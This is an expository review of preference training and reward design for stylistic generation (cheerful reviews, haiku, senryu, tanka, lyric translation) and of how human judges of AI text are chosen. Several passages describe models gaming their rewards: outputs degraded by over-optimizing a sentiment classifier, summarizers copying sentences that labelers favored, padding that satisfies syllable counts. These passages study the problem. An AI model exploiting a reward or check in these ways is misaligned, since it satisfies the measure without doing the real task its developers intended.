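Classifiers can work better on the kind of text they were made for. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used a sentiment classifier to train GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively, then had people rate the results:

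| Training | Sentiment | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a KL penalty | 4.36 | 3.16 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 3.58 | 3.46 |

Without the penalty, the policy could optimize the classifier's score more freely, and people found its text more positive but less coherent. The raters agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.12 and 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The difference in coherence is therefore less certain than the larger difference in sentiment.

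The choice of judges also favored the human-trained model. The Scale AI labelers who supplied its training data also judged the comparison. Its reward model could learn their habits from 5,000 of their choices, while the review classifier had no information about them. The labelers also followed a rule against offensive text, which the classifier had not learned. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the labelers who trained it, because a win shows that the model fits their judgments, which may not capture the real goal. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the labelers' preferences did not always match the researchers' own, mainly because the labelers liked summaries that copied whole sentences. Readers who had never worked on the project would have provided a stronger test.

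The two models may also have moved different distances from the baseline. The paper gives a KL target of 10 nats for the human-trained model, but no KL divergence for the classifier-trained model in this comparison. If the classifier-trained model moved further, some of its strange text could be due to the weaker constraint. The margin of 77% to 23% is far too large to be due to the chance selection of test passages, but it comes from a single pair of models.

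### Later runs of the code

OpenAI published its code, some of the human labels and small tuned models. The code repository, *lm-human-preferences*, is now archived, with a warning that the code may no longer work. OpenAI had tested the released code only with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, but the human labels are comparisons of text from the 774-million-parameter model. Anyone who uses them with the smaller model is therefore training it on judgments of a stronger model's writing.

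Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes the most thorough reproduction, a rewrite of the code in the newer PyTorch library. Its learning curves were nearly identical to those from OpenAI's code on both style tasks. The project's repository, *lm human preference details*, shows results from ten random seeds for each task on the 124-million-parameter model. This is good evidence that the training procedure works as described. But the curves show reward scores, and people did not judge the text again, so the project did not test the 88%, 86% and 77% results.

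The team reproducing the experiments used a similar collection of books because some of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted. They also set the KL target to 6 nats for both tasks, although the original paper gives 10 for sentiment.

The team found that training could change a lot depending on whether it used PyTorch's or TensorFlow's version of Adam, the optimizer that sets how far each update moves the parameters. The two versions add a small constant at different points in the calculation. With the same settings, PyTorch's version made much larger changes at the start. After two rounds of updates, the policy had moved about six times as far from its previous version as it did with TensorFlow, measured by approximate KL divergence, and PPO's clipping took effect more than four times as often.

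This made little difference to the final performance of the smallest GPT-2. On the largest GPT-2, the KL divergence in one sentiment run reached 17.5 nats, almost three times the target. Hugging Face solved the problem by writing a version of Adam that follows TensorFlow's formula.

Researchers still use versions of the mock task, such as the film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, because they require few resources and the true reward is known. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also uses a sentiment classifier as the reward for GPT-2 Large on film reviews, and trains the model with DPO on just 175 selected comparisons. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) adds a controller that adjusts a DPO-trained model's internal activity. One setting raised the sentiment score from 0.86 to 0.94 and the KL divergence per token from 0.018 to 0.028. Like the 2019 paper,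 both 2026 papers report reward together with KL divergence. These tests measure how efficiently a method raises a classifier's score, so they can't establish whether readers would find the text happier.

### A cheerful Shakespeare

A much smaller experiment applied the method to a weak model. Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum, a set of readings and exercises on aligning language models, suggests training a small model on Shakespeare and then using RLHF to make its output more positive. In *RLHF Shakespeare*, the programmer ckkissane (2022) did this exercise using a reward model trained on human labels to classify text as positive or negative.

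Before fine-tuning, the model wrote lines such as "Away, you'll be hanged and hang yourselves". Afterward, both published samples start with "Becomes him nobly; So do's Arcites mirth" and have the same second line. These lines come from *The Two Noble Kinsmen*, a play by Shakespeare and John Fletcher, and the samples depart from the original only in the third line. Fine-tuning had apparently made a memorized passage much more likely, perhaps because it contains "nobly" and mentions mirth twice, although the speech is about the moods of two men, one of whom is sad.

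The programmer concluded that the model had become more positive "at the expense of variety and coherence". The repetition is easy to see because the model wrote these samples without a prompt. The 2019 models always had a new passage to continue, so their smiling characters could appear in a different setting each time.

*RLHF from Shakespeare* describes a second attempt, by another student of the curriculum. The pretrained model's text was close to gibberish and hard to label as positive or negative, so the student used ckkissane's labeled data. At first, the fine-tuned model still wrote much like the pretrained one. The student blamed the project's small scale and advised improving the pretrained model and the reward model before working on the reinforcement learning.

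## Training models to write verse: human preferences and programmed rules

Developers have tried to train language models to write verse by using human preferences (as with cheerful prose), programs that count syllables and check rhymes, or both.

### An early attempt with poetry and music

OpenAI released the code for its style experiments in September 2019, and in November the writer Gwern Branwen began adapting it to poetry and music. Branwen reports in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* that the attempt failed.

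Branwen started with a small GPT-2 already trained on poems, but gave up on poetry after a few rounds. Many of the samples resembled modernist free verse, so Branwen had to judge them by their meaning, which was slow. The faults also differed from poem to poem, and Branwen doubted that a reward model could learn to recognize them from comparisons.

The project then switched to folk tunes in ABC notation, which writes music as letters and numbers that a language model can generate. In each of about 23 rounds, Branwen compared pairs of tunes, listening to about ten seconds of each and picking the better one, and then retrained the models. This produced 7,429 comparisons and took more than 40 hours. The number of decisions was somewhat lower because Branwen recorded each tie as two comparisons, one won by each tune.

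One problem was that OpenAI's code gives a fixed reward of −1 to text without a period in the right place. Most ABC tunes contain no periods, so they got −1 regardless of quality, and training could not favor the good ones. Branwen had overlooked the rule in OpenAI's paper and found it only while investigating why the reward model was so badly wrong about music.

Removing the penalty didn't stop the policy from collapsing into tunes that repeated one or two notes until they ran out of space. Branwen had relaxed the KL penalty, raising the target from 6 nats to 25, because the original setting seemed to stop the policy from trying anything new. When he returned to a strict penalty, the policy still failed, but it stayed stable for a long time and then collapsed suddenly instead of declining gradually. Branwen stopped the last run before it could collapse and used that model for the final test.

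The blind test covered only music, so it doesn't show whether preferences could have improved the poems. Branwen, the only rater, compared 210 pairs of tunes, each with one from the tuned model and one from an untuned model, and preferred the tuned model's tune 93 times (44%, although the figure on the page is 46%). The standard error for an even split of 210 pairs is about 3.5 percentage points, so the result is consistent with no effect or a slight worsening.

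Branwen mainly blames the small number of ratings, since some of OpenAI's tasks used up to 60,000. But OpenAI's happy and descriptive models needed only 5,000, so the number alone may not explain the failure. Branwen also compared unrelated tunes, while OpenAI's labelers compared continuations of the same passage. Such continuations have much more in common, so it is easier to tell what the listener liked about the preferred one. Branwen likens this to studying identical twins instead of random people. Poor training settings may also have contributed, because Branwen did not search systematically for better ones.

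The automatic ratings may also have done harm. A script saved time by marking a tune as the loser if it would not play or contained a known repetitive pattern. These ratings brought the data to 25,508 comparisons, about 71% of them from the script. Branwen suspects that the reward model therefore learned to recognize broken notation instead of good music.

### Haiku, senryu and tanka

The main formal rule of Japanese verse forms is a count of morae, short units of sound that roughly correspond to syllables, which makes it easy to separate form from quality. A haiku has three parts with 5, 7 and 5 morae. Pardinas, Huang and Vazquez (*Leveraging Human Preferences to Master Poetry*, 2023) note that models trained on example haiku may still miss this count, wander off topic or write something incoherent or toxic. They studied whether a reward learned from human feedback could improve the haiku.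 In 2024, two Japanese teams tried similar methods on other forms.

Ota, Kawahara and Nomura (2024), in *おもしろい川柳の生成* ("Generating Funny Senryu"), trained a Japanese GPT-2 to write senryu, which have the same 5-7-5 pattern as haiku but are often ironic or satirical. They divided the training into three stages:

1. The model learned to control length and topic from 2.3 million sentences of Wikipedia. The researchers split each sentence into phrases and put the number of morae in each phrase in front of the text, along with the title of the section.
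2. It learned what senryu are like from about 580,000 examples on a submission site.
3. It learned to be funnier through PPO, with a reward model trained on people's choices between senryu.

For the third stage, the team prepared five senryu on each of 400 topics, mostly written by the model but including some winners of human contests. Comparing every possible pair gave 4,000 pairs, and ten crowd workers voted on each. The reward model had to separate the two senryu by more when the vote was more one-sided. In the usual form of this method, the loss is

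loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m),

where the margin m was 3 for a unanimous vote, 2 for 9–1 or 8–2, 1 for 7–3, and 0 for anything closer. The paper prints m outside σ, presumably by mistake, because the logarithm would then be undefined for any margin of 1 or more.

Crowd workers judged 100 poems from each model. At least three of five had to agree that a poem was a senryu, and ten rated how funny it was on a four-point scale:

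| Training | Accepted as senryu | Funniness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on senryu | 18 | 1.701 |
| Stage 1 only | 4 | not rated |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 70 | 2.202 |
| Stages 1, 2 and 3 | 71 | 2.390 |

Preference training made the senryu slightly funnier and had no visible effect on their mora counts. The paper gives no margin of error for the 0.19 gain in funniness. In its examples on the topic of sports, the model wrote roughly, "I'm injured, so ice skating will do," before preference training and "My mother-in-law's verbal attacks never have any brakes" afterward. The second is funnier, but it has little to do with sports.

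In *RLHFを用いた「面白い」短歌の自動生成の試み* ("An Attempt to Generate 'Interesting' Tanka Using RLHF"), Haneda, Urakawa and colleagues (2024) worked on tanka, a longer form with 31 morae in a 5-7-5-7-7 pattern. To train a reward model, they paired 2,490 poems that had at least 10 likes on a tanka website with 2,490 that had exactly one, rather than asking people to compare poems. The model gave the more popular poem a higher score in 77% of test pairs. Likes are a noisier signal than direct comparisons because they may also depend on who posted a poem and when.

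Supervised training on 11,299 tanka reduced the average length of the model's output from 92.1 morae to 30.5, close to the target of 31, but the average score from the reward model fell from −0.342 to −0.495. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 0.724 and left the average length at 31.3. As in the senryu study, supervised training seems to have improved form and reinforcement learning quality, but here quality was measured only with the reward model. The final score was higher than the average for popular human tanka (0.247), which could mean that the poems were excellent or that the policy had learned to produce what the reward model overrates.

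Most of the poems also still missed the 5-7-5-7-7 pattern after both stages, though their average length suggests they followed the form more closely. The reward model did little to correct this because it had been trained on real tanka and hardly responded to other text. It gave the sentence "Tonight's menu is grilled meat" a score of −0.02, well above the average for tanka with one like (−0.639). A program that counted the morae in each part could have rejected the sentence.

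### Teaching form with labeled text

The first stage of the senryu project adapted a method from *PoeLM* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022), which taught models to write formal verse in Spanish and Basque without showing them any poems. Any prose can be cut into phrases at its punctuation marks, and a program can count each phrase's syllables and identify its final sound. The team put this information in front of each block of text as control codes, which are extra tokens that describe the text to come. For example, one code might mean "11 syllables" and the next "ends in -echo". The model then learned to predict the next token in the usual way, with help from the codes.

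To get a poem, a user supplies the codes for a verse form. For the first four lines of a Spanish sonnet, each line's code specifies 11 syllables, and the codes give lines 1 and 4 one ending and lines 2 and 3 another. The model had never seen this regular pattern in its training text, but it had learned what each code meant.

When asked for verse in a given form, the model met all the requirements in 30.9% of Spanish samples and 23.4% of Basque ones. An ordinary model trained on the same text without codes never did. At the Spanish rate, ten samples have about a 97.5% chance of including at least one valid poem. The researchers generated 3,000 candidates, removed the invalid ones with a program, and chose the one the model scored as most fluent. The most common fault in Spanish was rhyming a word with itself, which ruled out 31.1% of samples. The codes specified the ending sound, and repeating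 a word is an easy way to match it.

After a program had checked the poems' form, people could still sometimes improve on the automatic choice. When volunteers picked the best of the system's top six poems, judges ranked the volunteers' choice above the automatic one 38% of the time and below it 26%. In the remaining cases, the two were the same poem.

Another approach uses token-free models, which process text as characters or bytes instead of tokens, so their input includes the spelling of each word. Haneda and colleagues cite ByGPT5, a token-free model by Jonas Belouadi and Steffen Eger from 2023 that writes quatrains with controlled rhyme and meter. Access to spelling should make rhyme easier to learn, although it doesn't solve the problem of words that are spelled alike but pronounced differently.

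Supervised training with labels still works well on current models. In *Shaer*, Abbas, Fakih and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Arabic model on about 109,000 classical poems, without using rewards or preferences. Each poem was labeled with its meter, the variant of that meter, the number of half-lines and a description of the content. On 3,481 test requests, a separate meter classifier detected the requested meter in 95.2% of the fine-tuned model's poems, compared with 26.5% before fine-tuning. The share with exactly the right number of half-lines rose from 44.5% to 83.4%, though it was 98.4% for poems of one to three full lines and only 29.0% for poems of 11 to 20.

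The meter results also beat the 79.6% scored by Fanar-Diwan, a model described in *Fanar 2.0* (2026) and fine-tuned on 118,000 classical poems. Fanar-Diwan was designed to handle short-vowel marks as it writes, because meter depends on short vowels but Arabic text usually omits the marks. The comparison is loose because each system received its requests in a different format.

Shaer's poems had better form than the untuned model's, but the results for content were mixed. Three language models judged the poems and gave Shaer higher average scores for following the description and for poetic quality, but lower ones for meaning, fluency and coherence. Shaer also does not control or measure rhyme, although the lines of a classical Arabic poem share a rhyme. Its success is therefore evidence that labeled poems can teach meter, but does not show that they can teach every formal rule at once.

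### Correcting drafts with a program

A program can also check a finished draft, report any errors and prompt the model for another draft, as in the Greek system by Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina. But the model may fix a reported error and introduce another that the program doesn't check for.

In *Refining Metrical Constraints in LLM-Generated Poetry with Feedback*, Agirrezabal and Gonçalo Oliveira (2025) asked two open models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, for English poems with a set number of lines or syllables, and pointed out mistakes for up to ten rounds. The models rarely needed help with the number of lines but almost always needed it with syllables. Feedback brought the counts closer to the target, but the models sometimes got there by adding words to the ends of lines, which broke correct rhymes.

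Each line of a poem about a briefcase had to have 13 syllables. The third line changed from "Businessman's trusty daily mate" to "Businessman's trusty daily faithful mate friend truly", and the last line became "Filling hands with weighty heavy loads slowly today". The revised poem passed the syllable check, but the added words are padding.

The program gave better feedback than the language models did, partly because it counted syllables more accurately. In a small test on six poems, it got 76% of its counts right, compared with 62% for Gemma 2 and 25% for Llama 3.1. Because the program still makes mistakes, a model that follows its feedback will sometimes spoil a correct line.

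*Jiuge-Tuiqiao* (2026) helps people revise classical Chinese poems. It rejects drafts with the wrong number of characters or a faulty rhyme, and it restores any characters that the user has locked. It is more lenient about tones. Drafts with at most two tonal mismatches come first, but if there are too few of them, the system may offer others with a warning, so the user can accept a small formal fault for the sake of a better line.

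### Four rewards for translating lyrics

Feedback corrects one poem at a time, but reinforcement learning can use the same checks to train the model to follow the rules without being corrected. In *LyriCAR*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to translate English song lyrics into Chinese that fits the original music. They used GRPO and gave each translation four rewards.

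The format reward checks that the translation keeps the markers between sentences, so that the lines stay separate. Its formula subtracts the average relative difference between a quantity and its target, but the paper doesn't define that quantity.

The rhythm reward compares the length of each line, d, with its target number of syllables, t:

rhythm = 1 − (|d₁ − t₁| + |d₂ − t₂| + …) / (t₁ + t₂ + …).

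If two lines should have 8 syllables each and the translation has 7 and 10, the score is 1 − 3/16, or about 0.81. This partial credit rewards the model for getting closer to the target even when it can't yet match it exactly.

The rhyme reward averages the similarity between the endings of neighboring lines:

rhyme = (sim(σ₁, σ₂) + sim(σ₂, σ₃) + … + sim(σ_{N−1}, σ_N)) / (N − 1),

where N is the number of lines and σ stands for the ending of each one. (The paper prints the rhythm and rhyme formulas under each other's headings.) Suppose that sim is 1 for a rhyme and 0 otherwise. Four lines that all rhyme then score 1, and two couplets (AABB) score 0.67. Alternating rhymes (ABAB) score 0, although Shakespeare's sonnets use them. The formula therefore favors one rhyme throughout a passage, and it can't be used for other schemes without changes. Ending every line on the same word would also earn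 full marks, unless sim excludes repeated words.

For the quality reward, a language model scores a translation −1, 0 or 1 based on whether it conveys the original meaning and cultural content. To save computing, the model judges only translations with an ambiguous score between 0.5 and 0.7, which cuts its work by about 80%. That score probably comes from the other three rewards. If so, the model never checks the quality of a translation that does very well on form.

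The final reward is a weighted sum of all four, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. The researchers also introduced harder lyrics in stages. In one version the stages had a fixed length, and in another the model moved on when its reward stopped changing much:

| Model | Rhyme | Rhythm | Judged quality | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before training | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 77.37 |
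| All lyrics at once | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 79.82 |
| Fixed stages | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 80.37 |
| Adaptive stages | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 81.12 |

COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, is the most informative column because the other three are rewards that the model trained on. The increase in COMET suggests that rhyme and rhythm improved without a loss of meaning. But no one read or sang the translations for the study. The researchers also did not remove the rewards one at a time, so it's unclear how much the quality reward contributed.

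### Removing the quality score

Ye, Li and Xu (2024) did test this in an earlier study, *Sing it, Narrate it*, which translated songs from musicals into Chinese. They collected human scores for the fluency, accuracy and literary quality of 3,938 translated lines, then trained two reward models to predict them, one for basic quality (fluency and accuracy) and one for literary quality. On new lines, the models' scores correlated with human scores at 0.65 and 0.53, respectively.

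The team used these reward models to filter training data and to choose among finished translations, not for reinforcement learning. For each line, the system wrote 40 candidates, found the rhyme that worked best for the whole passage, and wrote 40 more using that rhyme. It then picked the combination with the lowest total penalty. A line added to the penalty if it had the wrong length or did not rhyme with the last line, and high scores from the reward models reduced it.

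The researchers repeated the selection without the quality scores, so that only length and rhyme counted:

| How the system chose lines | Rhyme | Basic quality | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample per line, no choice | 0.387 | 3.103 | 70.28 |
| Length and rhyme | 0.876 | 2.974 | 68.62 |
| Length, rhyme and quality | 0.810 | 3.715 | 70.57 |

Choosing by rules alone gave the best rhymes but the worst translations, worse than taking the first sample. The best-rhyming candidates are often not the best translations, so a system that selects only for rhyme will tend to pick distorted sentences. Adding the quality scores kept most of the improvement in rhyme and brought COMET back to slightly above its starting level. The basic quality score rose much more, but it was one of the scores used for the selection.

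The lost rhymes may not have mattered to listeners. Four music enthusiasts heard the full system's translations and those of an older system that rhymed more often (0.95 against 0.81). They rated the full system higher for the quality of whole passages (2.58 against 2.08) and about the same for fit with the music.

### Dividing the work between rules and judgment

These results suggest using programs to score what can be counted and judgment to score everything else. The lyric experiment is the best evidence, because it changed only the scoring and showed what each part of the score contributed. The tanka reward model was learned from people's reactions, and its scores barely depend on whether a poem's form is right.

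Programmed rules and human preferences also seem to work better when they are kept separate. Branwen combined the script's results with human preferences in the same training data, and the script's results outnumbered the human preferences by more than two to one. If the script had instead filtered out broken tunes beforehand, the reward model could have been trained only on musical preferences. This would have removed one suspected cause of the project's failure, though it might not have been enough to make the project succeed.

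Once most lines rhyme, a few more rhymes may be worth less than a natural sentence, so a rule works better as a minimum standard than as a score to maximize. The rules also have to cover every formal property that matters. The briefcase poem shows what can happen when a program checks only one.

Even the countable properties of verse require a good program to check them. Ormazabal and colleagues left out English because they could not find a public tool that divided words into syllables and detected rhymes well enough. Stress patterns are even harder to check, and most of the systems above avoid them by working with forms whose meter depends only on the number of syllables or morae.

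Form and quality are not fully separate. In the senryu study, the largest gain in funniness came from adding the Wikipedia stage before fine-tuning on senryu. This raised the score from 1.701 to 2.202, although the stage taught only length and topic. Without it, the model's senryu were often incoherent, and a poem that makes no sense is unlikely to be funny. Training on human preferences then added less than half as much. Ota and colleagues still provide the clearest evidence here that preferences can improve verse, because people rated the result.

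More recent systems provide little new evidence on this point. LyriCAR uses a language model to judge quality, and Shaer learns from existing poems without any judgments. Neither they nor the Japanese studies compare human preferences with programmed rules on the same verse task. The closest comparison is still by Ye and colleagues, but they tested rules with and without a quality score, not preferences alone, and they were choosing among translations, not training a model. A direct test would train copies of one model separately on a rule-based reward, on human comparisons and on both, then have a program check the form and new readers judge the poems.

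## Measuring success: which readers judge, and what they notice

A high win rate among the training labelers shows that they prefer the model's output, but not that the output has the property the developer wanted. If they chose samples for other reasons, the model learns to write text that fits those reasons, and the same labelers still approve of the result. The clearest example is the summarization models that Ziegler and colleagues trained alongside their style models.

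### Summaries that copied their sources

The team used 60,000 comparisons to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, to summarize Reddit posts, and did the same for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In the final test, labelers from the same company as in training, following the same instructions, preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. These figures alone don't show that the model summarized better than people do.

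The model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. The researchers also tested a program that copies the first three sentences of any text. Labelers preferred its output to the human summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news, and slightly preferred it to the trained model's output. A program can therefore reach a 96% win rate over human summaries without any training.

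Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to penalize false statements and repetition, but not copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found only six accurate ones by the pretrained model in each set. A copied sentence usually stays true, so labelers tended to reward it. A model that first learned from human-written summaries and then from preferences copied less and made more mistakes:

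| Training | Whole sentences copied (Reddit, news) | Accurate summaries out of 30 (Reddit, news) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 71%, 98% | 26, 29 |
| Human summaries, then preferences | 6%, 30% | 11, 20 |

Accuracy doesn't easily explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The second explanation is that copied sentences are quick to check. A labeler who recognizes a sentence from the article knows the article supports it, but has to read carefully to check a paraphrase. Labelers could work faster by mainly looking for copied sentences, and the researchers didn't catch the habit in time.

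Both explanations may be right, and the experiment can't separate them. The accuracy check left out the human summaries, and the team had cut each source text to 500 tokens. If labelers saw only the shortened text, a true statement taken from later in the article would have looked like a mistake.

### Trained writers and general readers

Readers may also disagree because they want different things from a text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had two groups judge the same pairs of literary excerpts. One group was 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing, and the other was 516 general readers with college degrees, recruited online.

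The graduate writers also wrote the human excerpts, but none judged their own work. Each excerpt was at most 450 words long and imitated one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same assignment as the writers, including 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt in random order, without knowing which was which. Some chose the better-written excerpt, and others chose the one closer to the author's style. The study collected 10,920 judgments.

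The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For writing quality, the trained writers' ratio was 0.13, which the paper describes as a roughly eightfold preference for human text. But this ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the ratio is

(p / (1 − p)) / ((1 − p) / p) = (p / (1 − p))².

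A ratio of 0.13 therefore means that the trained writers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time, not one time in nine. The first two rows below come from this conversion, and the last two are the paper's own estimates:

| AI excerpt and question | Trained writers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted model, author's style | 29% | 51% |
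| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, author's style | 74% | 80% |

The two groups thus reached opposite verdicts on the quality of the prompted models' writing. The trained writers also agreed with one another more on writing quality (κ = 0.41) than the general readers did (κ = 0.08). If both excerpts in a pair are equally popular overall, these figures mean that two trained writers chose the same excerpt about 70% of the time, and two general readers about 54% of the time.

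Trained writers and general readers seem to have noticed different things. Software for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, and the more confidently it flagged an excerpt, the less the trained writers liked it. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of this effect. General readers cared much less about whatever the software detected. A developer who relies on general readers may therefore not hear about a model's verbal habits, even those obvious to a trained writer.

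After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 living authors, both groups switched to preferring the AI excerpts, and the detection software flagged only 3% of them. The researchers cut the books into passages, had a model describe the content of each one, and trained GPT-4o to reproduce the passage from the description. This was supervised training, with no comparisons between outputs and no reward model. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can remove the habits that trained writers dislike, but not that training on human comparisons would do the same.

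The trained writers' preference for the fine-tuned model's prose was also fairly small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 63%, and each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt.

### Reader profiles

In *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025), researchers tried to explain such disagreements by modeling each reader separately. They combined five existing datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 annotators, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of topics and changes in mood. The idea is that reader j gives a story the score

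U_j = w_j1 × x_1 + w_j2 × x_2 + … + w_j17 × x_17,

where each x is a feature of the story and each w is the importance of that feature to the reader. In practice, the team trained a more flexible model for each reader, because simple weighted sums predicted choices less well. They then grouped the readers by which features mattered most in their models.

The readers fell into two groups. One, which included most lay readers, responded to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, and tended to like long, elaborate sentences as long as the text was still easy to read. The other, which included most critics and professional writers, responded to themes, rhythm, rhetorical variety and mood. The stories these experts liked had a less consistently positive mood, so a model successfully trained to be cheerful may appeal to them less.

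The grouping algorithm didn't know who the experts were, so the match with expertise is informative. But each dataset had mostly one kind of reader, and the experts usually compared AI with stronger human writers:

| Readers | Human writers | How often readers favored AI |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | Ordinary writers | 58% |
| Literature students | Writing students | 23% |
| Critics | Novelist Patricio Pron | 13% |
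| Critics and writers | *New Yorker* authors | 2% |

Business students might also have preferred the *New Yorker* stories. The AI models and rating scales differed too. Only 13 of the 101 annotators were critics or professional writers, and 68 came from the dataset with business students. Chakrabarty and colleagues provide better evidence that the readers themselves differ, because both their groups judged the same texts.

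### What lay readers notice in verse

Two older experiments with poems show that a test can easily miss a difference readers might care about. In 2018, Lau and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of quatrains, one by a person and one by a machine, and asked which the person had written. The workers were right 67% of the time when the machine's poems came from a language model without a rhyme component, but only 53% of the time, close to guessing, when they came from the full system, which controlled both rhyme and meter. Yet a literature professor who rated the same systems found the full system's poems far less readable and moving than the human ones.

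The researchers then removed the meter component, and the workers' accuracy stayed at 53%. They concluded that lay readers judge by rhyme and largely ignore meter. The evidence is good for rhyme but weaker for meter. The professor had given the language model without either component 4.07 out of 5 for meter and the full system 4.10, so removing the meter component may have changed the meter too little for anyone to notice.

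Porter and Machery (2024) ran a larger test with poems that GPT-3.5 wrote in the style of ten famous poets, including Chaucer, Dickinson and Plath. Readers correctly judged whether a poem was by a human or an AI 46.6% of the time, and they rated the AI poems more highly on average. About 90% of them read poetry no more than a few times a year. The researchers suggested the AI poems were easier to understand, since readers complained more often that the human poems didn't make sense.

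The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) replied in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that the poems were easy to tell apart. Davis proposed calling a poem AI-written if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. This rule was right for about 88% of the poems. Davis devised it after seeing them, so that figure is somewhat inflated, but the rule also correctly classified 85% of 702 human poems in an anthology. The readers could have used the same clues but didn't know what to look for. Davis thinks they would have scored very well after seeing five examples of each kind.

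Non-experts can prefer poems with weaker literary reputations. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) describes a 2015 study that sorted poems into quality groups according to where they had appeared. Non-expert judges often gave the "Good" group the lowest ratings and the "Bad" group the highest. Of the study's nine criteria, novelty correlated best with the groups, at 0.38. The groups reflect editors' taste, so the non-experts weren't necessarily wrong, but their approval is poor evidence of what editors would think.

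### Newer tests of AI poems

Readers have not become better at spotting AI poems as the models have improved. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025), 126 Czech speakers judged whether stanzas were by GPT-4.5 or by Czech poets. They were right 45.8% of the time overall and 40.2% of the time for modern verse. Pure guessing would rarely produce 40.2% over about a thousand judgments, so the readers probably noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. They liked the AI stanzas more on average, and they tended to credit the stanzas they liked to people.

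Readers showed a similar habit in a Japanese experiment. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) gave 144 students a mixture of AI haiku and prize-winning human ones. The students identified authorship with 49% accuracy for GPT-5 and 67% for a Japanese version of Llama 2, a much older model. Their ratings of qualities such as fluency and coherence predicted which haiku they believed were human, but not whether those beliefs were correct.

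Some literary background doesn't seem to help readers much in telling AI poems from human ones. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates labeled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems as human. In a small test in *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people who knew English poetry correctly identified 45% of the AI poems and 43% of the human ones.

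Specialists who compared poems directly produced a different result. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five native speakers who had specialized in Korean literature ranked sets of three poems by how naturally each read as human work. Each set had one human poem and two by GPT-5.2, one written from an ordinary prompt and the other with guidance based on measured features of form. The human poems won 61% of their pairwise comparisons, the guided poems 56% and the ordinary AI poems 33%. Readers who can't confidently label a single poem may therefore still see a difference when they compare several. The small gap between the human and guided poems suggests that much of the difference between human and ordinary AI poems lay in features a program can measure.

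None of these tests directly measures whether training produced a particular property. Readers may think a person wrote a model's verse because it is pleasant and clear, even if it lacks the strict meter or surprising rhymes the developer wanted.

### Designing an evaluation

To test whether a model has learned to write cheerful fiction, a developer should use judges who didn't label the training data and who resemble the intended audience. Expert judgment is expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained writers $7.50 for each comparison of writing quality, and at that rate 5,000 comparisons would cost $37,500. Lau and colleagues paid crowdworkers about one cent per pair of poems, which gives workers little reason to read carefully.

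Judges should see the texts in random order and without their sources. University of Michigan research (*Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, 2026) found that people judged identical writing as less authentic and enjoyable when they believed AI had helped to write it. Hiding the source doesn't stop readers from guessing it. In the Czech experiment, readers gave an average liking score of 2.3 to poems they believed were human and 1.0 to poems they believed were AI. Believing a poem was AI may have lowered its rating, or disliking the poem may have prompted the guess. Asking about authorship only after collecting all the ratings would at least avoid drawing attention to it. Showing the poems as images, as Lau and colleagues did, also makes it harder for workers to look up the human ones.

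Each question should name one property. "Which passage is happier?" and "Which passage follows better from the text before it?" may have different answers, and a single question about quality hides the difference. When Abbas and colleagues had three people judge Arabic poems, each person scored coherence, meaning, fluency and poetic quality separately, using written definitions. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.75 to 0.90, far higher than the κ of 0.08 for general readers' choice of the better-written excerpt, although the texts and scales were too different for a strict comparison. A reader who likes a poem may still score it highly on everything. Giving each question to different people would reduce this problem.

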